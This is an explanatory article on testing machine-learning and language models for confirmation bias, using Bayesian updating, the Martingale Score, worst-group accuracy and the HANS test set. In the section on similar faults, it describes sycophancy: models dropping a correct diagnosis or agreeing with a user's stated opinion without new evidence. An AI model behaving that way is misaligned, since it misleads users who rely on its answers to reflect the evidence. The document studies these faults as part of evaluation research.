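# Testing machine-learning models for confirmation bias with contrary evidence and adversarial cases

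## What confirmation bias means in a machine-learning model

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks. Psychologists have run experiments on it in people since about 1960. More recently, researchers have begun to test machine-learning models (programs that learn from examples) for a similar fault. A model shows confirmation bias when it gives too little weight to inputs that count against the answer it already favours. This matters most where evidence arrives gradually and later evidence can overturn an early impression, as in medical diagnosis. Confirmation bias is hard to test for because most of the reasons a model can get a case wrong are not bias.

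### The bias in people, and what carries over

Much of the machine-learning literature borrows its definition of confirmation bias from a review in psychology. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. People tend to look for information that would support their view, avoid information that might count against it, and give more weight to supportive evidence. They may still consider opposing evidence but work harder to discredit it or explain it away. Memory is biased in the same way. In mock trials that Pennington and Hastie reported in 1993, participants were more likely to remember a statement as trial evidence if it fitted their verdict, even when nobody had made the statement at the trial.

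Nickerson counts one-sided reasoning as confirmation bias only if it is unwitting, which excludes a lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose. He also finds that the bias needs no motive, since people test hypotheses one-sidedly even when they have no stake in the answer. That finding makes it reasonable to look for the bias in a machine. The requirement that the bias be unwitting must be dropped for models, because a test based only on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish deliberate selection from unwitting selection.

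For a model, "belief" can only mean an answer it expresses or a probability it assigns, with no claim about an inner life. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) use this definition in *DERELAB*. Their benchmark gives a model facts one at a time and treats the answer it gave on the previous turn as its "prior". *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), which covers a related bias, cautions that human-like behaviour in a language model is no evidence of a human-like process underneath.

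Weighing carries over best, because an evaluator can add evidence and see how the output changes. Interpretation also carries over, and an evaluator can sometimes separate it from weighing. On some of their problems, Sadhu and colleagues ask after each new fact whether the conclusion still holds and whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or left it unchanged. Several models correctly classified a fact as weakening the conclusion but still kept the conclusion, which is a failure of weighing rather than interpretation. Search carries over only to models that choose their own tests. Recall has the weakest counterpart, because a language model usually has the whole conversation in its input, though a system that writes its own notes could presumably omit contrary findings.

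### A patient with a cough and a fever

Suppose a model reads "cough and fever" and answers "pneumonia". Pneumonia is its favoured answer, the one it gives or leans towards before it receives the evidence under test. If it then receives a clear chest X-ray, that is contrary evidence, because it makes pneumonia less likely without ruling it out. A shadow on the lung would have been confirming evidence.

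Doctors have trouble with this very diagnosis. Nickerson describes a study in which Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead asked physicians at a walk-in clinic to judge, from history and examination, how probable pneumonia was. Among the patients they put at 80 to 90 percent, only about 20 percent had it according to the chest X-ray. (This shows that the estimates were far too high. It doesn't show that neglect of contrary evidence made them so.)

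A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of labels. The classifier in this example learned from records in which cough and fever usually went with pneumonia, so it uses them as a cue, meaning a feature that usually goes with one answer in the training data but does not settle it. When it receives the symptoms and the clear X-ray together, it still outputs "pneumonia". The term "confirmation bias" is slightly loose here because the classifier had no earlier answer to confirm, and its "favoured" answer is just the one it would output from the symptoms alone. But as in the human case, the contrary evidence is available and hardly changes the answer.

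A language model can fail in a way that looks more familiar. It answers "pneumonia", the user sends a report of a clear chest X-ray, and it repeats "pneumonia", perhaps adding that early disease does not always show on an X-ray. That explanation is sometimes correct, so a single reply like this is weak evidence of bias. An evaluator needs many cases to see whether the model shifts away from its first diagnosis as much as clear X-rays warrant.

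An agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as ordering tests, may never order the X-ray that could contradict its diagnosis of pneumonia. If it asks only about chills and phlegm, hears yes to both and writes a prescription, it never sees any contrary evidence to mishandle. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who goes wrong in much the same way. It also reports that language models often chose tests that fitted their current guess in a rule-guessing game adapted from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. The paper notes that a test is not always biased just because someone expects it to come out positive. For example, a doctor who believes a patient has pneumonia orders an X-ray expecting to see a shadow, but it can still come back clear. The agent's mistake is to ask only questions whose answers could hardly have changed its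 diagnosis.

### Two other uses of the term

In image-classifier training, "confirmation bias" has a separate technical meaning. Labelling images by hand is expensive, so a developer may label a few thousand, train a network on those, use it to predict labels for the rest, and then train it further on these predictions, called pseudo-labels. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, and training on them makes the network more confident in those errors, so it repeats them in the next round. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define confirmation bias as this overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels and observe that the resulting network tends to resist new changes.

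Arazo and colleagues' experiments show that the problem is worse when real labels are scarce. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network with 4,000 labelled images had an error rate of 11.40%. Mixup, a technique that trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, cut that to 7.16%. With only 500 labelled images, the error rate with mixup alone was still 32.10%. At that level, a training batch of 100 images contains only about one with a trustworthy label, and the researchers improved the results further by putting more labelled images in every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures the bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels once training has settled, and also finds it more severe when labels are scarce.

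The two faults are similar in that an early mistake becomes harder to correct. But the pseudo-labelling fault arises during training, when the network learns from its own predictions as if they were correct labels, and the remedies are changes to training. Researchers can find it without showing the finished network a contrary X-ray.

*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) uses the term in the other sense, for a model that amplifies the slant of its prompt. Its example is the food additive MSG. A model asked what current evidence concludes about small doses should report the consensus that MSG is safe. If the question is which health risks science has proven MSG to cause, the model is more likely to list harms and omit the consensus. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, many of them built around popular misconceptions, the language model Mistral 7B scored 64.2% with the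 original wording and 52.1% with wording that Kim and Torr class as negatively slanted. Only 29.9% of the questions got a correct answer under every wording (original, positive and negative).

The effect looks less general than Kim and Torr suggest. In the text, they report comparable declines on two further benchmarks, MMLU and BoolQ, but in their table the negative wording changes accuracy on these benchmarks by less than two percentage points for all three models, and sometimes raises it.

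The prompt-slant fault differs from the pneumonia one because a leading question is not evidence about MSG. A model that follows the question gives weight to something that deserves none, while the pneumonia model gives too little weight to the clear X-ray, which deserves a fair amount. Kim and Torr also concede that a user who really wants one side of the argument has no complaint when the model supplies it.

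### Faults that look similar

Plain inaccuracy is the easiest to separate. A model that is simply bad at reading X-rays will miss clear ones and shadows at similar rates, whereas confirmation bias is lopsided. Sadhu and colleagues measure the lopsidedness by taking the turns on which a model has just answered "yes" and computing

bias gap = accuracy after confirming evidence − accuracy after contrary evidence.

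A model that scores 60% after both supporting and contrary evidence reasons poorly but shows no confirmation bias, because the gap between its scores is zero. A model that scores 90% after supporting evidence and 60% after contrary evidence has a gap of 30 points.

Response bias, a preference for one reply regardless of the evidence, can produce the same gap. If the model has said "yes", the right answer is still "yes" after confirming evidence but normally not after contrary evidence. A model that favours the word "yes" will therefore do well after confirming evidence and badly after contrary evidence, even if it has no attachment to its earlier answer. The same problem arises in psychology, where Nickerson notes that people tend to go along with whatever hypothesis an interviewer's questions assume, which makes experiments on how interviewers test hypotheses harder to interpret. Wording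 the question both ways helps to detect response bias. A model that answers "yes" to both "Does this patient have pneumonia?" and "Is this patient free of pneumonia?" has a response bias. If it answers "yes" and then "no" despite an X-ray that shows no pneumonia, it is at least sticking to a diagnosis.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses Tversky and Kahneman's classic definition of anchoring, which is a shift in someone's estimate towards an arbitrary number they saw beforehand. For example, a model shows anchoring if its estimate of the chance of pneumonia rises because the patient is in room 90, since the room number isn't evidence about pneumonia. Confirmation bias can start from real evidence, such as a cough and fever, and the fault lies in how the model handles the evidence that comes next.

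Anchoring and confirmation bias can also differ within the same models. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven language models pairs of management scenarios, one plain and one containing a manipulation known to bias people, and measured how far the chosen option moved along a numbered scale. The models moved strongly in the human direction on anchoring, but all seven leaned the opposite way on confirmation bias. This reversal is only suggestive because the study used five scenarios per bias. The manipulations were also designed to be irrelevant to the decision, so the score measures sensitivity to irrelevant detail more than neglect of contrary evidence. Still, averaging the two results into a single "cognitive bias" score would hide the difference between them.

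Anchoring on the first answer seen is harder to distinguish from confirmation bias than anchoring on a number, partly because of the order in which evidence appears. Nickerson describes an experiment by Peterson and DuCharme in which people drew coloured chips and judged which of two urns they came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, leaving the evidence even. People still tended to favour the urn that had led at the start. An evaluator can test a model for the same effect by giving it the X-ray before the symptoms. If the final diagnosis changes with the order, order is at least part of the explanation.

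Seeing its own earlier answer also affects whether a model changes it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then gave them a second chance to answer, usually with advice. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. Seeing the first answer gave the model no new facts about the cities. To attribute a model's persistence to its earlier answer, an evaluator therefore needs a comparison in which the model cannot see that answer.

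Sycophancy is changing or choosing an answer to agree with the user when no evidence justifies it. In its simplest form, it is the opposite of confirmation bias. For example, a model diagnoses pneumonia, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model withdraws the diagnosis without new evidence such as an X-ray. One model can show both faults. Kumaran and colleagues found that models that held on to a visible answer also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it.

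If a user opens with "I'm fairly certain this is pneumonia" and the model then dismisses an X-ray that shows no sign of it, the transcript alone doesn't show whether the model is holding on to a diagnosis (confirmation bias) or agreeing with the user (sycophancy). Running the case again without the user's opinion helps to distinguish the two. Sycophancy itself can also arise through different mechanisms. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) traces a stated opinion into the model's internal signals several processing layers before the model retrieves its answer, while a bare "Are you sure?" works through a distinct set of components that suppress the original, correct answer.

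Published work often doesn't separate confirmation bias from sycophancy. *CogBias* (2026) lists sycophantic agreement among "confirmation-like behaviors". *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) uses "confirmation bias effect" for a model's preference for statements that match the belief in the prompt, which is closer to sycophancy. A reported finding of "confirmation bias" in a language model may therefore concern agreement with the user's opinion and involve no contrary evidence.

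### Why average accuracy is not enough

A contrary-evidence check gives a model evidence against its initial answer and measures how far that answer or the model's stated confidence moves. For a patient with a cough and fever, an evaluator records the model's probability of pneumonia, adds a clear X-ray and records the probability again. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives how far it should have moved. An adversarial test set contains cases chosen or built because someone expects models to fail on them. Here it might hold a few hundred patients with a cough, a fever and a clear X-ray who turned out to have bronchitis.

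Ordinary test sets can miss confirmation bias because contrary cases are often rare. In a test set of 1,000 patients, 50 might have evidence that contradicts the usual cue. A model that is 98% accurate on the other 950 patients and 20% accurate on these 50 gets 931 and 10 right, respectively. Its overall accuracy is 94.1%, even though it misdiagnoses four in five of the contrary patients. Raising accuracy on the contrary patients from 20% to 39% adds only 0.95 points to the average, the same as raising accuracy on the ordinary patients from 98% to 99%, so a developer who looks only at the average has no reason to prefer the improvement on contrary patients.

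## How far contrary evidence should move a prediction

To apply Bayes' rule to a clear X-ray, an evaluator has to know how probable pneumonia was beforehand and how strongly the X-ray counts against it. The strength of the evidence is often hard to estimate, partly because there is sometimes good reason for a model to discount contrary evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

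odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The ratio is above 1 for confirming evidence and below 1 for contrary evidence.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.9 probability of pneumonia, and X-rays come back clear for 15% of patients with pneumonia and 90% of patients without it (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio of a clear X-ray is then 0.15 / 0.90, or 1/6. Multiplying the prior odds of 9 to 1 by 1/6 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so a clear X-ray should lower the probability to 0.6. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients like this one, 900 have pneumonia and 135 of those have clear X-rays, while 100 don't have pneumonia and 90 of those have clear X-rays. Patients with pneumonia therefore account for 135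 of the 225 clear X-rays, or 60%.

So the model should lower its probability of pneumonia by 30 percentage points and still answer "pneumonia". An evaluator who checks only whether the answer changed would mark this correct response as stubborn. If a second test with the same likelihood ratio also came back negative, the odds would fall to 0.25 and the probability to 0.2, and the model should then change its answer. This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Another X-ray taken an hour later would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes, so it should get much less weight.

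### Caution versus confirmation bias

A model that changes its prediction too little after a clear X-ray may do the same after every kind of evidence, so this alone does not show confirmation bias. People usually underreact to evidence too. In an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and a second holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones from it. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red urn at 70 or 80 percent, but the correct figure is 97 percent. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviews the many experiments of this kind and finds that underreaction is far more common than overreaction.

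The usual way to measure it comes from the economist David Grether, who ran updating experiments in 1980. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into an addition, and Grether's model puts a weight on each part:

log(odds after) = d × log(odds before) + c × log(likelihood ratio)

A perfect Bayesian has c = d = 1. A value below 1 means the person gives too little weight to the evidence (c) or to the starting belief (d). Researchers estimate c and d by regression on many judgments, with a constant and an error term added. In the two-urn problems that Benjamin pooled, c was about 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that gave participants incentives.

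We can't detect confirmation bias from a single c, because it averages over confirming and contrary evidence. The solution, which Benjamin credits to a 2017 experiment by Charness and Dave, is to estimate a separate weight for each. Confirmation bias is then a smaller weight on contrary evidence than on confirming evidence. Unlike the accuracy gap that Sadhu and colleagues use, these weights reflect how far a probability moved even when the answer stays the same.

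The X-ray shows why both weights matter. On the invented figures, a shadow turns up in 85% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it, so its likelihood ratio is 8.5. Three models that all start at 0.9 would respond as follows:

| Model | Weight on contrary evidence | Weight on confirming evidence | Probability after clear X-ray | Probability after shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
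| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Biased | 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The clear X-ray alone doesn't distinguish the cautious model from the biased one, because both end at 0.79. Comparing raw changes in probability is also misleading, because a belief that starts at 0.9 has little room to rise. The biased model rises by only 9 points after the shadow and falls by 11 after the clear X-ray, so it looks more responsive to contrary evidence than to supporting evidence, even though a Bayesian would have fallen by 30.

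Underweighting the starting belief can also hide the bias. A model that gives contrary evidence half its proper weight, and its own starting belief a weight of 0.59, still reports the correct 0.6 after the clear X-ray because the two errors cancel. This could realistically happen if models resemble people, since Benjamin finds that people typically underweight their starting beliefs too. Starting every case at 0.5 would remove d, the weight on the starting belief, from the equation because the log of even odds is zero, but the model would then have no favoured answer for the evidence to contradict. An evaluator therefore has to vary both the starting probability and the strength of the evidence.

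Even with coloured chips, the evidence for the bias in people is weaker than the evidence for general caution. Charness and Dave found that participants overreacted to confirming draws, but two other economics experiments that Benjamin reviews tested for the bias and did not find it. In a 1967 experiment by Pitz, Downing and Reinhold, many participants left their estimate unchanged or even raised it after a single contrary chip. Two years later, Pitz found that this asymmetry almost vanished when participants could not see their previous estimate. Similarly, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer far more often when its first answer was hidden.

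### Measuring language models against Bayes' rule

A researcher can calculate the likelihood ratio for chips, but someone has to estimate it for a news report or a doctor's letter. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a forecasting system, reports that asking a language model for the log likelihood ratio in one step produced inflated weights. These often had the wrong sign, so that evidence against an event counted in its favour. Having the model score separately how well the evidence fitted each outcome worked better.

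Models may also give answers too extreme to use. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats psychology experiments on language models. In one experiment, 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from Claude were infinite, meaning the model had assigned zero probability to the evidence if the claim was false. Bayes' rule then requires complete certainty in the claim, and the regression has no finite value to use.

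In another experiment from the same paper, the two models' reported probabilities were close but not equal to those calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the models' own earlier figures. This is a test of consistency, and a biased model can pass it if the bias is in how it interprets the evidence rather than how it weighs it. For example, if a model wrongly estimates that clear X-rays are nearly as common with pneumonia as without it, its likelihood ratio will be close to 1, and its probability of pneumonia can stay near 0.9 after a clear X-ray without any inconsistency.

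*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares language models' probabilities with those from a program that calculates the exact Bayesian answer from the same evidence. Within a single dialogue, the probabilities from recent reasoning models generally obeyed the basic rules of probability. But when the models had to state probabilities without reasoning first, their answers diverged substantially from the program's after only a few pieces of evidence, across model families and release years. Turning on the models' reasoning modes improved the updates. The paper measures the distance between two probability distributions, which gives the size of an error but not its direction, so a large distance could mean that a model either overreacted to the evidence or neglected it.

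A regression slope does show whether a model updates too much or too little. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the belief changes of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, with Bayesian ones over repeated games. The slope was close to 1 early on and fell below 1 later, meaning that the model first updated by about the right amount and then by too little. One slope for all evidence can't show confirmation bias, but a decline like this could distort a test for it. If contrary evidence always comes at the end of a long conversation, a model that has started to update less on all evidence will look biased. Putting the confirming evidence last in half the cases would guard against this.

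### When keeping a belief is rational

All of this assumes that the evaluator and the model give the evidence the same weight, which they may not. *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning*, a blog essay, gives an everyday example. When a friend near Berkeley reports a coyote in the hills, the listener believes her. When the same friend reports a polar bear outside her house, the listener assumes that she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. Accepting the report that fits the listener's expectations and dismissing the one that doesn't looks just like confirmation bias, but it is sensible here.

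The best-known experiment on the subject can be interpreted the same way. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 undergraduates, half of them supporters of capital punishment and half opponents. Each participant read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. According to Benjamin, both groups moved towards a study's conclusion after reading a short summary of it. They then read a detailed account that included the study's methods, criticisms of the study and replies to them, and participants who disagreed with the conclusion returned to their original view. They also found more flaws in the study they disliked. After reading both detailed accounts, supporters said they had become more supportive of capital punishment, and opponents said they had become more opposed to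 it.

Professional training doesn't seem to stop people from favouring evidence that fits their beliefs. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) tested advanced science students and surveyed practising scientists on two sides of a controversy. Both the students and the scientists rated research reports as better when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs.

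Bayes' rule gives the reasonable size of the change. Suppose a source is accurate with probability 0.7 and otherwise guesses at random between two answers. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.9 hears the source deny it. If the claim is true, the source denies it only by guessing wrongly, with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the claim is false, the source denies it with probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. The likelihood ratio is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18, which lowers the claim's probability from 0.9 to about 0.61.

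The denial should also lower trust in the source for someone who started at 0.9. The total probability of a denial was 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.22. A perfectly accurate source denies the claim only if it is false, so the probability that the source is perfectly accurate and issues a denial was 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. After the denial, the probability that the source is accurate is therefore 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32, down from 0.7. For someone who started at 0.5, the same denial leaves trust in the source at 0.7 and lowers the probability of the claim to 0.15. Two people with different starting beliefs can therefore be right to judge the quality of the same report differently.

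But distrust doesn't justify staying at 0.9. The 0.61 already reflects the chance that the source was guessing. Someone who first marks the source down to 0.32 and then uses that figure to weigh the same denial counts the original belief twice and ends at about 0.82. According to Benjamin, Lord and colleagues made much the same criticism of their participants. The researchers accepted that people may reasonably think better of a study that fits what they know, but thought it was a mistake to use that slanted judgment of quality as grounds for becoming more convinced.

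Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, go further and show that even movement in opposite directions can be correct. In their example, Alice assigns a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the death penalty deters crime, but only 0.2 to the claim that most experts agree. Bob's figures are the reverse. Both assume that when the expert consensus is right, a study supports the truth 90% of the time, and that when it is wrong, researchers' bias makes either result equally likely. Alice and Bob then read one study on each side. Under Bayes' rule, Alice's probability that the death penalty deters crime rises from 0.8 to about 0.88, and Bob's falls from 0.2 to about 0.12. They move apart because conflicting studies suggest that the experts are wrong, and each of them thinks the experts are much more likely to be wrong if his or her own view is right.

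Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students in 1979 reasoned this way, only that the results can't rule it out. They also prove that if background beliefs affect the evidence only through the hypothesis, two people who agree on how the evidence depends on the hypothesis must shift their beliefs in the same direction. Draws from an urn meet this condition, unlike studies by researchers with their own opinions.

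Other critics doubt that the polarisation is as common as its fame suggests. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found it in four studies when participants reported how their attitudes had changed. Benjamin notes that critical reviews, including one by Gerber and Green in 1999, report that the effect tends to disappear when researchers compare beliefs measured before and after the evidence. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concludes that polarisation is real but infrequent, and that some of what earlier work counted as polarisation was people with no firm view forming one. Evaluators testing a model should therefore record the probability it assigns before and after the evidence, rather than ask it whether the evidence changed its prediction.

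How far a model should move depends on how reliable the source is. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.9, then moves to 0.85 after reading an unattributed report against it, may be neglecting the report. Or it may be assuming that such reports are right only about 61% of the time, in which case 0.85 is correct. The evaluator can't tell which unless the test states the source's reliability or asks the model to rate the source before showing it the report. If the model is told that the source has been right on 85% of similar questions, the correct probability is about 0.61. Tests that edit the evidence are harder to interpret, because an agent may also have reason to distrust data that suddenly reverses its earlier results.

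### A test that needs no right answer

For many questions nobody can supply a likelihood ratio, but an evaluator can still check whether the possible updated predictions, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original prediction, as Bayesian updating requires. Alice's case illustrates this. By her own figures, there was a 40% chance that the two studies would conflict, as they did, which raised her confidence to 0.88. There was also a 30% chance that both would agree with her, which would have raised it to 0.96, and a 30% chance that both would go against her, which would have lowered it to 0.54. The weighted average is 0.8, the confidence she started with.

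For any Bayesian, the average future belief in a claim equals the present belief. P(H) is the present probability of a claim H, and P(H | e) is its probability after a finding e. The average future belief is the sum of P(e) × P(H | e) over every possible finding. Each product equals P(H and e), the probability that the claim is true and the finding turns up. Exactly one finding will turn up, so the products add up to P(H). Mathematicians call this the martingale property. If people can predict that the evidence will make them more confident, they should already be more confident now.

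Dorst, in *Rational Polarization* (2023), points out that the property holds whatever someone's background beliefs and however they distribute their trust. Explanations like the one about Alice can therefore make polarisation rational in a particular case, but not polarisation that people can see coming. (Dorst goes on to argue that predictable polarisation can be rational after all, by rejecting the standard Bayesian assumptions.)

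Researchers have used the property to test language models since at least 2024, when Falck, Wang and Holmes found that models violated it on simple synthetic data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies similar conditions to question answering, where a true likelihood may not exist, and checks only whether a model's successive predictions are coherent with one another.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a measure of what they call belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing leaning. They take many questions, record a probability before and after a stretch of reasoning, and fit a straight line:

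change in belief = a + M × starting belief

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the line is flat and M is zero. A positive M means that high starting beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model tends to strengthen the belief it began with.

He and colleagues tested six models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two from DeepSeek and two from the Llama 4 family. One set of questions, taken from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, asked about future events. Another came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, and the third asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no special instruction, told to question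 their own opinion, or told to argue only for their existing belief.

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and instruction had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. These scores measure change per reasoning step, so the effect can add up. A score of 0.037 means that the predicted probability for a question starting at 0.9 rises by about 3 percentage points per step relative to one starting at 0.1. With debate, however, 12 of the 18 forecasting scores were negative, and none of the 18 was statistically distinguishable from zero.

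All three negative chain-of-thought scores come from paper review under the instruction to argue only for the existing belief. The score measures one-sided reasoning, so it should have been highest there. Averaged over all the experiments, it differed little between instructions, at 0.082 for the one-sided instruction, 0.075 for none and 0.072 for the self-critical one. A further regression that separates the effects of model, domain and instruction does find more entrenchment under the one-sided instruction, but the negative scores still need some explanation.

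To check whether the Martingale Score is related to accuracy, He and colleagues compared it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. In the forecasting experiments with chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one worse than 0.25. They could not show the same link for paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers.

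### What can mislead the Martingale Score

A model whose predictions never change gets a perfect score, even if a hundred clear X-rays should have changed them. The score detects only predictable changes in belief, so it misses this complete neglect of evidence: every change is zero, which makes the slope zero.

The score can also be positive for a model that uses evidence perfectly. Suppose an underconfident forecaster gives half of the questions a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.4, but the events happen 80% of the time in the first group and 20% of the time in the second. The forecaster then sees conclusive evidence and moves every belief to 1 or 0, including from 0.6 to 0 when the evidence shows that the event didn't happen. On average, beliefs rise by 0.2 in the first group and fall by 0.2 in the second. The starting beliefs differ by 0.2 and the average changes differ by 0.4,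 so the slope is 2, about twenty times the average for the Reddit questions.

The martingale property concerns what a Bayesian expects by its own probabilities, while the score averages over what actually happens. The two agree only if the starting probabilities are calibrated, meaning that claims given a probability of 0.6 turn out true 60% of the time. Overconfidence lowers the score. If claims at 0.9 are true 70% of the time and claims at 0.1 are true 30% of the time, conclusive evidence gives a slope of −0.5, which could conceal a real tendency towards entrenchment. Poor calibration also complicates the link with Brier scores, which He and colleagues compared with the absolute value of the Martingale Score. A model with badly calibrated starting beliefs could do poorly on both measures without neglecting any evidence.

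Noise in the measured starting belief lowers the score. If a measurement is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and the belief will appear to have fallen. For a model with a true slope of zero whose starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2, independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 produce a slope of about −0.06. Such noise can't explain the mostly positive results, and if anything the true slopes would be larger.

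However, the way He and colleagues measured belief could push the score up. They had GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and fill in a probability after every step. They told it to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the probabilities measure how persuasive GPT-4o found the reasoning and may differ from what the reasoning model would have reported. GPT-4o also received all the steps at once. If the later steps influenced its ratings of the early ones, the early ratings would be closer to the later ones and create a positive slope even for a perfect Bayesian. Other judges agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78 for three language models, and 0.72 and 0.88 for two people who rated about 20 problems each), but this doesn't rule out a shared error.

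The biggest limitation here is that the models received no new evidence from outside. They reasoned about information they already had, so a positive score may mean that they generated one-sided arguments. That is a form of confirmation bias, but a different one from underweighting a clear X-ray. He and colleagues suggest extending the method to models that search for outside evidence, but note the difficulty of keeping the search from revealing the answer when a question's outcome is already known.

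## Test sets where the model's usual cue points the wrong way

A classifier usually gives only one answer per input, so contrary evidence is the part of the input that conflicts with a learned cue, such as a clear X-ray when the patient has a cough and a fever. An evaluator collects many such inputs and counts how often the classifier follows the cue to a wrong answer. Likelihood ratios matter less here because a model that weighed the rest of the input properly would usually get the case right.

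### Accuracy by group

Suppose 1,000 patients fall into four groups, depending on whether they have the cue (cough and fever) and whether they have pneumonia. A model with invented scores does as follows:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever | 392 of 400 correct (98%) | 8 of 40 correct (20%) |
| Other symptoms | 6 of 10 correct (60%) | 539 of 550 correct (98%) |

The cue agrees with the true label for 950 patients, and the model gets 98% of them right. For the other 50, the cue conflicts with the label, and the model gets 14 right, or 28%. This 70-point gap is the basic measure of how much the model depends on the cue. Overall accuracy is 94.5%, but worst-group accuracy, the lowest figure in the table, is 20%.

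Keeping all four groups separate also helps distinguish reliance on the cue from response bias. A model that simply tends to answer "pneumonia" would do badly on the 40 patients who have a cough and fever but no pneumonia, but well on the 10 who have pneumonia without the usual symptoms. This model does badly on both groups, as a model that follows the cue would.

Worst-group accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups and it is tested on 25 cases per group, the worst measured score will average about 84%. Test sets therefore need many of the rare cases, and researchers have found several ways to make them.

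### Templates that defeat a word-overlap rule

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. MNLI, a large training collection for this task, has 2,419 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in all but 261 of them. A model can therefore do well by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of its words.

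McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the HANS test set to catch models that use this rule. They wrote 30 sentence templates, half fitting the rule and half breaking it, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer called the judge", although the words are the same. To keep the test fair, they avoided implausible sentences, such as one in which a book reads a student, and used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

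BERT, then a state-of-the-art language model, scored 84% on MNLI after training on it. Its accuracy on HANS, where guessing would give 50%, depended almost entirely on whether the rule was right:

| Version of the rule | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis reuses the premise's words | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | 99% | 4% |
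| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 98% | 16% |

The six scores average about 55%, so the overall HANS score would look like random guessing, even though BERT gave the same answer nearly every time.

Every HANS pair contains the overlap cue, so HANS covers only the top row of the two-by-two table. A model that answered "entailment" to everything would produce the same pattern. BERT's MNLI score rules this out, since such a model would get only about a third of MNLI right.

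People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, though three linguists scored 97% on HANS. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the word-overlap rule probably didn't cause their mistakes.

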